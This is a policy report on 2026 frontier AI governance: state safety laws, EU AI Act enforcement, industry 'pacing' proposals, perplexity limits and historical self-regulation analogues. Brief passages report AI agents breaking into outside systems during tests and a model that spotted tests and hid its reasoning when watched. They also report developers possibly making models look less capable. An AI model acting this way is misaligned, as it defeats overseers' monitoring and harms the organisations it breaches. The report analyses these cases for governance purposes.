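Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects more orders to correct problems than large fines in the first year, as happened under earlier EU digital laws. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) quotes his view that an order to stop using a system could be more disruptive than a one-time penalty.

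### Companies write the rules they have to follow

The state laws make a large developer's own safety framework legally binding, but the company still decides how much to promise in it. The fine for violations gives companies another reason to use the vague wording already common in these frameworks, since a promise only to consider a pause is very hard to break.

Companies can also change their frameworks. California and New York require a developer that makes a material change to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but neither state requires a regulator to approve the change. A developer could therefore weaken a rule that was about to delay a release and justify the change afterwards.

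Ayobami points out that Meta's framework required safeguards only when a model had all the capabilities needed for a particular threat, while OpenAI or Anthropic might act when it had only some of them. The same model could therefore require safeguards at one company but not at another, and a state law that holds each company to its own framework would allow both outcomes.

Illinois's auditors will not fully solve this. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), in the version the state Senate passed, has the auditor report whether the developer substantially complied with the law and assess the developer's internal controls. The auditor does not have to decide whether the developer's danger thresholds are low enough, so a developer that perfectly followed a weak framework could get a clean report.

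The EU system is stronger here. Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories to the code must give the AI Office frameworks that meet specified criteria for managing risk. The AI Office can therefore object to a framework's contents as well as to a signatory's failure to follow it. Officials still need the expertise and confidence to do this, especially where the science is unsettled.

### The case that these laws still bind

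Defenders of the state laws can reply that a company controls its framework but not everything else it must disclose. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the framework. A company that claimed to have run a test it had skipped would break the law, however vague its framework was. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, which probably protects a bad forecast, but a false account of past events is much harder to excuse.

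Concealment is riskier for a company when its employees can report it. SB 53 forbids retaliation against safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation. If such an employee shows that reporting contributed to a punishment, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. These protections cover only employees responsible for handling the risk of critical incidents, but an older California law still protects other staff who report violations.

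Insiders can report anonymously through a secure EU inbox. Companies that build products on another developer's model can also complain about that developer. But according to Help Net Security, the complaints tool for the general public does not cover the duties of general-purpose model developers.

Incident reports should help regulators notice problems that a framework missed, but the American definition of an incident is narrow. Under SB 53, most kinds of critical incident involve death, injury, or harm from a risk on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Another kind involves a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring and materially increases catastrophic risk. In July 2026, agents running on two OpenAI models broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a test. No deaths or injuries are known, so OpenAI probably had no duty to report the break-in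 to California unless the models deceived it in that way.

Audits will expose developers to the most scrutiny. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the auditor will see unredacted documents, and that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, but cannot make payment depend on the result. The developer may also restrict note-taking or require the auditor to work on its premises.

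Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of qualified auditors, because financial auditors may know little about AI safety and AI safety researchers may never have conducted a formal audit. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes an earlier draft of SB 53 that delayed audits until 2030 to give the profession time to grow, but the final law does not require audits.

The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill. They may want competitors to face the same scrutiny, or they may have judged that the audits would burden them little. Either way, their support is weak evidence that an audit would stop a valuable release.

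On balance, the laws make it harder for a company to lie about its safety policy or quietly abandon it, but they do much less to make the policy strict. A company can satisfy most of the states' requirements by publishing a weak framework, following it and accepting the criticism.

### An EU law that waited for its standards

The EU planned to start applying the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems in August 2026. These systems serve sensitive purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and most are far less capable than a frontier model. The Act sets general requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight, and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards.

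In 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards by the end of April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay and gave the missing standards as a main reason, since companies would otherwise have to comply without knowing what officials would accept. Under the proposal, the duties would have started after the Commission confirmed that standards and other guidance were ready, or on a fixed final date if that came first.

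The law that followed uses fixed dates instead. It delayed the duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, it delayed them by a year, to 2 August 2028. Fixed dates are an improvement because a slow committee could otherwise have kept postponing the law.

Many governments would have struggled to enforce the rules on schedule even if every standard had been ready. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which national office would act as the contact point for market surveillance. Companies had also lobbied for more time.

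The delay did not affect the rules for general-purpose models, which rely on the Code of Practice. The code was also late, but only by about ten weeks. A small group of independent experts can evidently work faster than committees that need agreement across Europe's national standards bodies. But a code may have less support from the companies that have to use it, as Meta's refusal to sign suggests.

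### What regulators have done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The earlier date is probably right, because Mätzler's firm represents model developers in dealings with the office. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* calls the requests the EU's first step to enforce the Act.

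According to Mondaq, the office sent one set of requests to developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It sent another to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with it. Arab48 reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients, so the EU can at least question some developers that American standards do not reach. Publishing a model's weights does not exempt its developer from the systemic-risk rules.

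The summer's security incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic were a harder case for the AI Office. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into real organisations during security tests, because a mistake had left the test environments connected to the internet. On 6 November the Commission sent both companies more questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe.

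Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She added that companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing. That seriously limits any reporting duty, because a developer cannot report incidents it has not noticed.

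Legal experts also disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a blog post relaying a Euronews report. If it does not, the EU's largest fines would not cover the year's best-known failures of control.

Political pressure may also make the Commission cautious. Soares reports that after the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. Nearly four months into enforcement, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) was still reporting questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, and appeals from civil society groups for full enforcement.

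Of the three state laws, only California's is already in force. Incident reports filed under it are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders can learn little about how companies are complying. The state's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, but it will contain only anonymised totals.

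## Can rival AI companies agree to slow down together?

None of the laws described so far limits how fast a company can improve its models. In the middle range of the race game, being careful was the better choice only for a developer that expected its rival to be careful too. Companies in that position have a reason to slow down together, and in 2026 some of them began to discuss doing so publicly.

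Employees of frontier AI companies raised this question first. At the end of July, 1,224 of them signed an open letter about the automation of AI research, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They wrote that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down on its own, and that the world lacked the tools to slow all of them at once. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, report that the official accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic backed the letter and that it later passed 1,300 signatures.

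### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive called for deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called this "pacing". He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building the next generation, a process called recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed by the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, and thought that more capable agents with the same faults could have done catastrophic damage.

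He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer admits embedded evaluators. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
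3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, without waiting for anyone else. Amodei considered it essential for verifying any later promise about pace, and compared it to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

Amodei had seen little point in the 2023 calls for a pause. Models then could barely act on their own, so researchers would have learned little from studying them longer. Current models show many of the faults that researchers want to understand. He thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time well. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* lists the work he had in mind, including better day-to-day operations, more testing and research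 into what happens inside a model.

### Support came faster than commitments

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and said OpenAI would also adopt evaluators with employee-like access. Elon Musk's first response was "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that this does not endorse any particular policy. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

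Altman committed only to the first step, and the other two endorsed the general idea. In these responses, none of the three promised to train a model later or more slowly.

According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. That would help prevent misuse by customers but would do little about recursive self-improvement, because a company can use an unreleased model for its own research.

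### Why competitors can't simply agree to do less

American antitrust law makes Amodei's second step risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually condemn a bare agreement between competitors to limit output without considering its benefits. If three bakeries agree to bake less bread, customers pay more or go without. Similarly, AI subscribers could pay the same price for a weaker product than competition would have produced if three companies agreed to improve their models more slowly.

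Good intentions are a poor defence under US antitrust law. In the 1970s an American association of engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 and held that arguments against competition itself must be made to Congress.

The law treats the parts of Amodei's plan differently. A company can invite evaluators in without making an agreement with a competitor. Competitors can often write safety standards together, because courts weigh the benefits of a standard against any harm to competition. A shared limit on the rate of progress is much closer to the bakery example. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support, and he asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering talks about safety. Altman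 said safety work does not need to wait for a waiver.

On 18 September, six days after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. Their central allegation is that the leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

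The subscribers have a difficult case because they have to prove that the companies made an agreement, and similar public statements by several executives don't prove that. American law also generally protects competitors who jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would reduce competition. But even a weak case can discourage companies from talking, because a successful antitrust plaintiff receives three times the loss. If a court found that 10 million subscribers had each lost $20, the companies would owe them $600 million.

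The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, reported in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators. There are good general reasons to prefer guidance. An exemption puts some conduct beyond the reach of the courts, and executives who meet under one to discuss safety could also discuss prices or customers. Guidance leaves the law as it is and explains what regulators consider acceptable. In 2014, for example, the two federal antitrust agencies announced that companies would be unlikely to break the law by sharing technical information about cyberattacks.

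A similar statement could cover incident reports and test methods for AI. It would not protect an agreement to limit the pace of development nearly as well, since guidance does not bind a judge or stop a subscriber from suing. For a shared limit on pace, companies would probably need Congress to either grant an exemption or impose the limit itself. A limit set by law would also apply to companies that did not want to join.

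### Washington and Beijing object

President Trump opposed a slowdown, saying that the United States was ahead of China and had to stay there because "whoever wins AI wins" (Reuters, cited in Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). China's state-run *Global Times* described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

Both objections have some basis in the plan. Amodei wants to seek China's cooperation on safety without loosening export controls, so China would be discussing restraint with a country that was still denying it chips. American companies would also slow down before anyone knew whether China would follow.

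ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* suggests that a US slowdown would also slow Chinese developers, because they benefit from following American ones. They do this by training on American models' outputs, adopting methods that American companies have already proved and obtaining secrets through spies. The article puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. It concludes that limits on research inputs such as compute would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it.

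American AI companies might keep their full lead over Chinese developers even if they waited longer to release new models. Suppose learning from released American models saves Chinese developers six months, and American companies hold back each new model for an extra six months. The Chinese developers would then lose about six months of new models to learn from. This argument is about averages, and a developer with less to copy might put more effort into its own research. But it weakens the claim that any American slowdown would give China the lead.

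The White House accepted voluntary safety measures in its September accord with six companies, but no limit on the speed of AI development. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the signatories will meet regularly to develop standards, which could later become law. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the agreement leaves each company to find its own auditor and does not specify a single testing method.

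### The models kept coming

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after the first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Google released four Gemini 4 models in the autumn, the last on 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

These releases show no sign that competition had eased, but they don't prove that anyone broke a promise. Amodei had said from the start that pacing would not halt training or technical progress, and a company may have finished most of the work on a model months before releasing it.

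OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in 2026 after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI used the time to tighten security and run more safety tests. The testers found that Astra could tell about half the time that it was in a test, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. OpenAI released Astra although the testers had told the company that they could not determine whether it was safe.

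That pause was expensive and gave the company information it would otherwise have lacked, but the company still went ahead with the release. Rodriguez blames competition, and points out that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows it to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

### How much the evaluators can see

Anthropic has acted on the first step by starting to work with embedded evaluators. But Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given outsiders the full employee-like access they promised. He praises both for letting evaluators in, and attributes the shortfall to the companies' need to protect their intellectual property, which makes full access expensive and inconvenient.

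Showing outside evaluators how a company trains its models carries a predictable risk, because an evaluator may visit a competitor next, whereas an employee who learns how to train a better model signs a contract and usually stays for years. The details that would best reveal how fast a company is moving are also the ones a rival would most like to have. Anthropic has already removed many such details from METR's published work.

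Even partial access has been useful. After METR reported in November on what it had found inside Anthropic, many forecasters brought forward their predictions of when AI would automate its own development. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz was surprised that they had needed METR's report to persuade them, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration themselves. The reaction suggests that people believed an outside evaluator more readily than a company trying to attract investors. If so, evaluators could also help companies trust each other.

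But evaluators mainly make the companies' work visible. In Gan's model, audits that don't limit speed don't slow the race. Audits would matter more once they had a limit to check, and by November the companies had begun to propose limits.

### The Paris Call

The first multinational text of that month was the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on 9 November by six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

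The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Google's absence matters a great deal for pacing, because an agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic would leave out a close competitor that is not far behind either of them. The shared alerts may still be useful, since a fault in one company's agents can appear in another's. But the phrase "where appropriate" leaves the decision about testing to whoever would have to pay for it, as does the discretionary wording in the companies' own safety frameworks.

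### OpenAI proposes a common limit

Any agreement on pace needs a way to measure how far each company has progressed. In September, Nathan Lambert argued on *ModelTalk*, a podcast with Schneider and Sun, that nobody can measure the frontier. On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested a measure called perplexity.

Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text. At each point in a test document, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln(p) over the document, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower figure means better prediction. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a log-perplexity of −ln(0.5), or about 0.69.

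OpenAI tested its models on passages from its own code that it had kept out of their training. The figures below come from The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). The last column converts each figure into a typical probability (a geometric mean), assuming natural logarithms.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
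|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A later model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further major new capabilities | 0.70 to 0.68 | 50% to 51% |

Small improvements in prediction have come with large changes in what models can do. Pachocki proposed that developers jointly commit not to go below a certain level of prediction error until they reach a specific safety milestone, such as a replacement for the current method of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning. Further limits would follow. Altman supported the proposal and connected it to the companies' promise under the White House accord to develop standards together.

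Such a limit could soon start to constrain AI companies. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to OpenAI's data and found that log-perplexity had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since then. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one.

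A limit on perplexity also has an advantage over a limit on training compute. It applies to the result of pretraining, so better pretraining algorithms would not weaken it in the same way. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) made this point but doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure for pacing.

Perplexity per token is hard to compare between companies because their models split text differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a document equally well, each with a total loss of 760, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300. The first has a log-perplexity of 0.76 and the second about 0.58, so the second appears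 to have passed a limit that it hasn't reached. Dividing the loss by the number of characters would remove this distortion. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test set.

Larsen and colleagues worry more about improvements made after pretraining, which can make a model much better without lowering its perplexity. They think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for later training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers, which could then build something stronger despite the limit.

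A developer could also cheat by making its model appear less capable than it is. For example, a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on any text containing one, but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick immediately, but subtler versions might be hard to tell from ordinary design choices. And if companies keep inventing better algorithms while the limit holds them back, a company that breaks the limit or waits until it ends could catch up very quickly. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance.

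Pachocki did not name such a party. He also gave no figure for the first limit and no starting date, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. The Vanguard USA found no report of another developer agreeing to it. OpenAI did make a concession by publishing the data, because competitors can now see its progress.

### Anthropic delays a training run

Eight days later, on 30 November, Amodei published his second essay and announced several measures Anthropic had taken on its own. It had moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment (getting a model to behave as its developer intends). Amodei wrote that no security incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted the decision. The company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

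Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and Amodei describes the rule as an experiment. The company has paused general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. It also says it has moved more than 100 employees from capability teams to safety and security, and fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

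Amodei also asked Congress for a law that would impose similar duties on every frontier developer. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help improve its successors, and a qualified agency could lengthen that period. The government could also block the training or use of models whose safeguards were inadequate for their capabilities.

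Amodei called the six-week training delay "very substantial", because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a pause in AI research, estimates using its model that the training delay would set back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

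The group's computer model projects how quickly AI systems will take over AI research and estimates how much a given policy would delay milestones. The results span wide ranges, and Lifland reports the medians. The estimated effect of delaying training by six weeks is so small because Anthropic's other research continues. Staff and AI systems can spend that time finding better methods, so the January run should produce a stronger AI system than a November run would have. Lifland thinks the computer model slightly underestimates the delay to milestones, but even if the true figure were ten days, that would be less than a quarter of the six-week training delay.

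The same group has estimated the effects of other measures. The last row of the table comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026).

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, kept throughout the acceleration | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
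| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months to the same two milestones |
| 15% cap on the share of compute used for capability research, from January 2027 | About a year to a rapid, AI-driven acceleration |

A wait applies to each new model, so its effects add up, whereas a delay to one training run happens only once. The cap has a larger effect because it continuously slows the research itself. In an example of how a company might reallocate compute, Larsen and Dean reduce the share for capability research from 64% to 19% and raise the share for serving customers from 19% to 51%. The company would then have more compute for earning money, which might make the policy easier to accept.

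These estimates depend on assumptions about how quickly AI will speed up its own development, which nobody has yet observed in full. The 60- to 90-day estimate also generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement in a model. The ranking of the measures is more believable than the exact number of days.

### Nobody outside saw the original schedule

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post, asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know that the delay happened. The company never published the November date, and no outsider will see pretraining begin. Anthropic also decides when its security is good enough to proceed. Its 14-day rule depends on a distinction between safety and capability research that the company draws itself.

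Some evidence suggests that the delay is real. In the prospectus it filed on 26 October, Anthropic had already told investors that it had recently put off pretraining a new model for more than a month to better protect its weights against theft. It listed this among the risks to the business, where a false statement could bring lawsuits, so Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did postpone something. But the prospectus doesn't show how firm the original date was, or whether the run would have been ready by then.

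The timing of the announcement also gives reason for suspicion. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, 11 days before the essay was published, and rose by about 7% on the day of publication. Index funds had to buy the shares that day for unrelated reasons, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

### Trust, self-interest and six weeks

Some critics see pacing as a way for the leading companies to protect themselves. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when it asked everyone to slow down, and was preparing to sell shares while telling investors about a $30 trillion market. A slower race could preserve its position, and rules written with its help could be harder for smaller competitors to follow.

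The cartel charge doesn't yet fit the facts, because a cartel needs a shared limit on output and the companies have not agreed on one. They spent the autumn releasing models in quick succession. Amodei has also asked for things that a cartel would not usually want, including government power to block his own company's models and ordinary liability even for companies that obey the new rules. The charge that this is publicity is harder to dismiss, because a company can benefit from looking careful whether or not it is sincere. Karpf is willing to accept that Amodei's concern is genuine, but objects to letting the industry police itself. Amodei agrees at least that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

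On the more hopeful view, small sacrifices can teach rivals to expect restraint from each other, as the race game's middle range requires. Some evidence supports this. OpenAI copied Anthropic's promise on evaluators, then published data that helps its competitors. Anthropic delayed a training run without making the delay depend on what others did, whereas the support for a pause that Amodei and Hassabis had expressed in January was conditional. But a sacrifice builds trust only if rivals can see it and believe it. They can read OpenAI's perplexity figures but can't check them, and they have only Anthropic's word for the dates of its training run. Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitment to pause also gives them a reason to discount promises about the future.

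The steps so far are far too weak for the problem Amodei described. He wanted an extra year or two, and gaining even one year would take more than 120 three-day delays like Anthropic's. Lifland expects that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement.

The six weeks can be judged by their effect on security as well as by days of delay, since Anthropic gave security as one of its reasons. Better protection against theft could matter a great deal even if dangerous capabilities arrive on the same date, because a thief would get the benefit of all the research behind a stolen model without any of the developer's restraint.

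Amodei and Lifland may also both be right about the size of the delay. Customers could wait six weeks longer for a better model, a serious commercial cost when competitors are only a few months apart, while the research that brings dangerous capabilities closer would be delayed by only a few days. If so, Anthropic chose a form of restraint that costs it a lot for each day it delays that research. A cap on research compute would be more efficient, but only if competitors accepted it too. They currently lack an agreed measure, an auditor with full access, and clear permission to make the deal.

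## What happened when other technologies were restrained by similar means?

Other industries and governments have tried to restrain dangerous technologies, often without independent inspectors or penalties for cheating. Six of these attempts are documented well enough to compare.

### Two industries that policed themselves

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans came to distrust the whole chemical industry, and the share with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the industry's US trade association responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which all of its roughly 180 members had to adopt.

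The programme had six codes with over 100 management practices. One code required companies to keep reducing their waste, but each company decided by how much. Companies graded their own progress every year. A board member of the association described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had expelled nobody by the time King and Lenox (2000) measured the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*.

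King and Lenox used federal records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Member companies polluted more than comparable companies when the programme began. In one statistical model, they then improved more slowly than companies outside it. In a second model, which allowed for lasting differences between companies, membership made no significant difference, but there was little data for this comparison because few companies joined or left after 1990. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so looking only at members' falling emissions could have made the programme seem successful.

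Companies chose whether to join, which makes it harder to compare members with non-members. A company that expected to struggle to cut pollution might have joined to get help, in which case its slow progress would not be the programme's fault. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, criticise King and Lenox's main model for ignoring this. They found that such companies did tend to join, so a comparison that ignores the problem makes the programme look worse than it was. But correcting for it revealed no benefit. Their published estimate, based on 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, is that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

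Membership did benefit the companies. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after the industry set up the programme. King and Lenox suggest that membership made it hard for outsiders to tell good companies from bad ones.

Self-regulation may have a better record on accidents than on pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*. In *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, Li and Khanna count this among the studies in which self-regulation improved performance. That would make sense, because an explosion damages the company's own plant and makes the news, while much of the harm from steady pollution falls on the neighbours.

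From 2005, Responsible Care also required members to get certificates from outside auditors. The requirement seems to have changed little. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* found no discernible average effect on emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, found no significant effect on accidents. The auditors certified a company's management system, much as they do under ISO/IEC 42001, and the certificate set no limit on emissions.

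The American nuclear power industry reacted very differently to its own disaster, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979. By December the utilities had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect them. After the 2010 oil spill, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling looked for models that the oil industry could copy. It described how INPO worked by that time.

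INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years, sending about 20 people for two weeks. Some were permanent staff and others were on loan from rival utilities. INPO graded each site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president read the grades to the chief executives of all 26 utilities in private, and anyone whose site got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. The industry's insurer could also see the grades and charged well-run sites less. INPO's 2010 budget was $99 million, just under $1 million for each of the 104 reactors.

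In 1984, INPO's inspectors began reporting serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including staff asleep at work. The owner's response did not satisfy them, and INPO's concerns led the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, to order the plant to shut down. When the owner submitted a recovery plan, a panel convened by INPO condemned it so strongly that several top executives lost their jobs.

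The nuclear industry's collective radiation accident rate fell to a sixth of its 1980s level, and automatic emergency shutdowns became much rarer. The commission gives INPO only part of the credit. How much INPO contributed is hard to establish because every utility belonged to it, so there are no non-members for comparison.

In *Hostages of Each Other*, the main history of INPO, Rees calls its success surprising. In King and Lenox's summary of Rees's explanation, INPO did better than Responsible Care because there were fewer companies, government regulation limited the competition between them, and the NRC was a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" that could punish anyone who ignored INPO. The utilities also knew that another meltdown anywhere could put them all out of business.

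INPO has had failures too. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Lochbaum (2008) points out that INPO's standards are higher than the NRC's, so a plant that falls below the NRC's must already have fallen below INPO's. If INPO's enforcement had worked, it would have corrected the decline before the plant fell below the legal minimum.

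### A moratorium that scientists kept

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. Some worried that a modified bacterium could escape from a laboratory and spread disease. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment, including those that could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics.

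About 140 people met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to let most of the work resume under laboratory precautions that matched the risk. They kept a few experiments off limits. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into rules for the research it funded.

Nobody is known to have broken the moratorium. It required little of biologists, since it lasted about seven months, until the conference, and left them plenty of other experiments to do. Few laboratories had mastered the technique. Their scientists also had to publish to get credit, so they could not get credit for a banned experiment without revealing that they had done it. Most of them depended on public grants, which they could lose.

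Compliance became less reliable once laboratories were racing each other. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, which was competing to copy the insulin gene, used a piece of carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the results and repeated the work with approved material, but by then biotechnology companies had begun to form and money was at stake.

NIH relaxed its rules from the late 1970s, as the feared accidents did not happen. Asilomar therefore shows that scientists can voluntarily pause their research for a short time, but not whether the pause prevented any harm. The conference also set aside the question of biological weapons, while the Soviet Union was building a secret programme to apply the same techniques to them.

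### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no inspectors. Members report on themselves and discuss any suspicions with each other (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024).

The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention, joined it and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. At its peak the programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at institutes that appeared to do civilian medical research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The US government suspected the truth but could not prove it.

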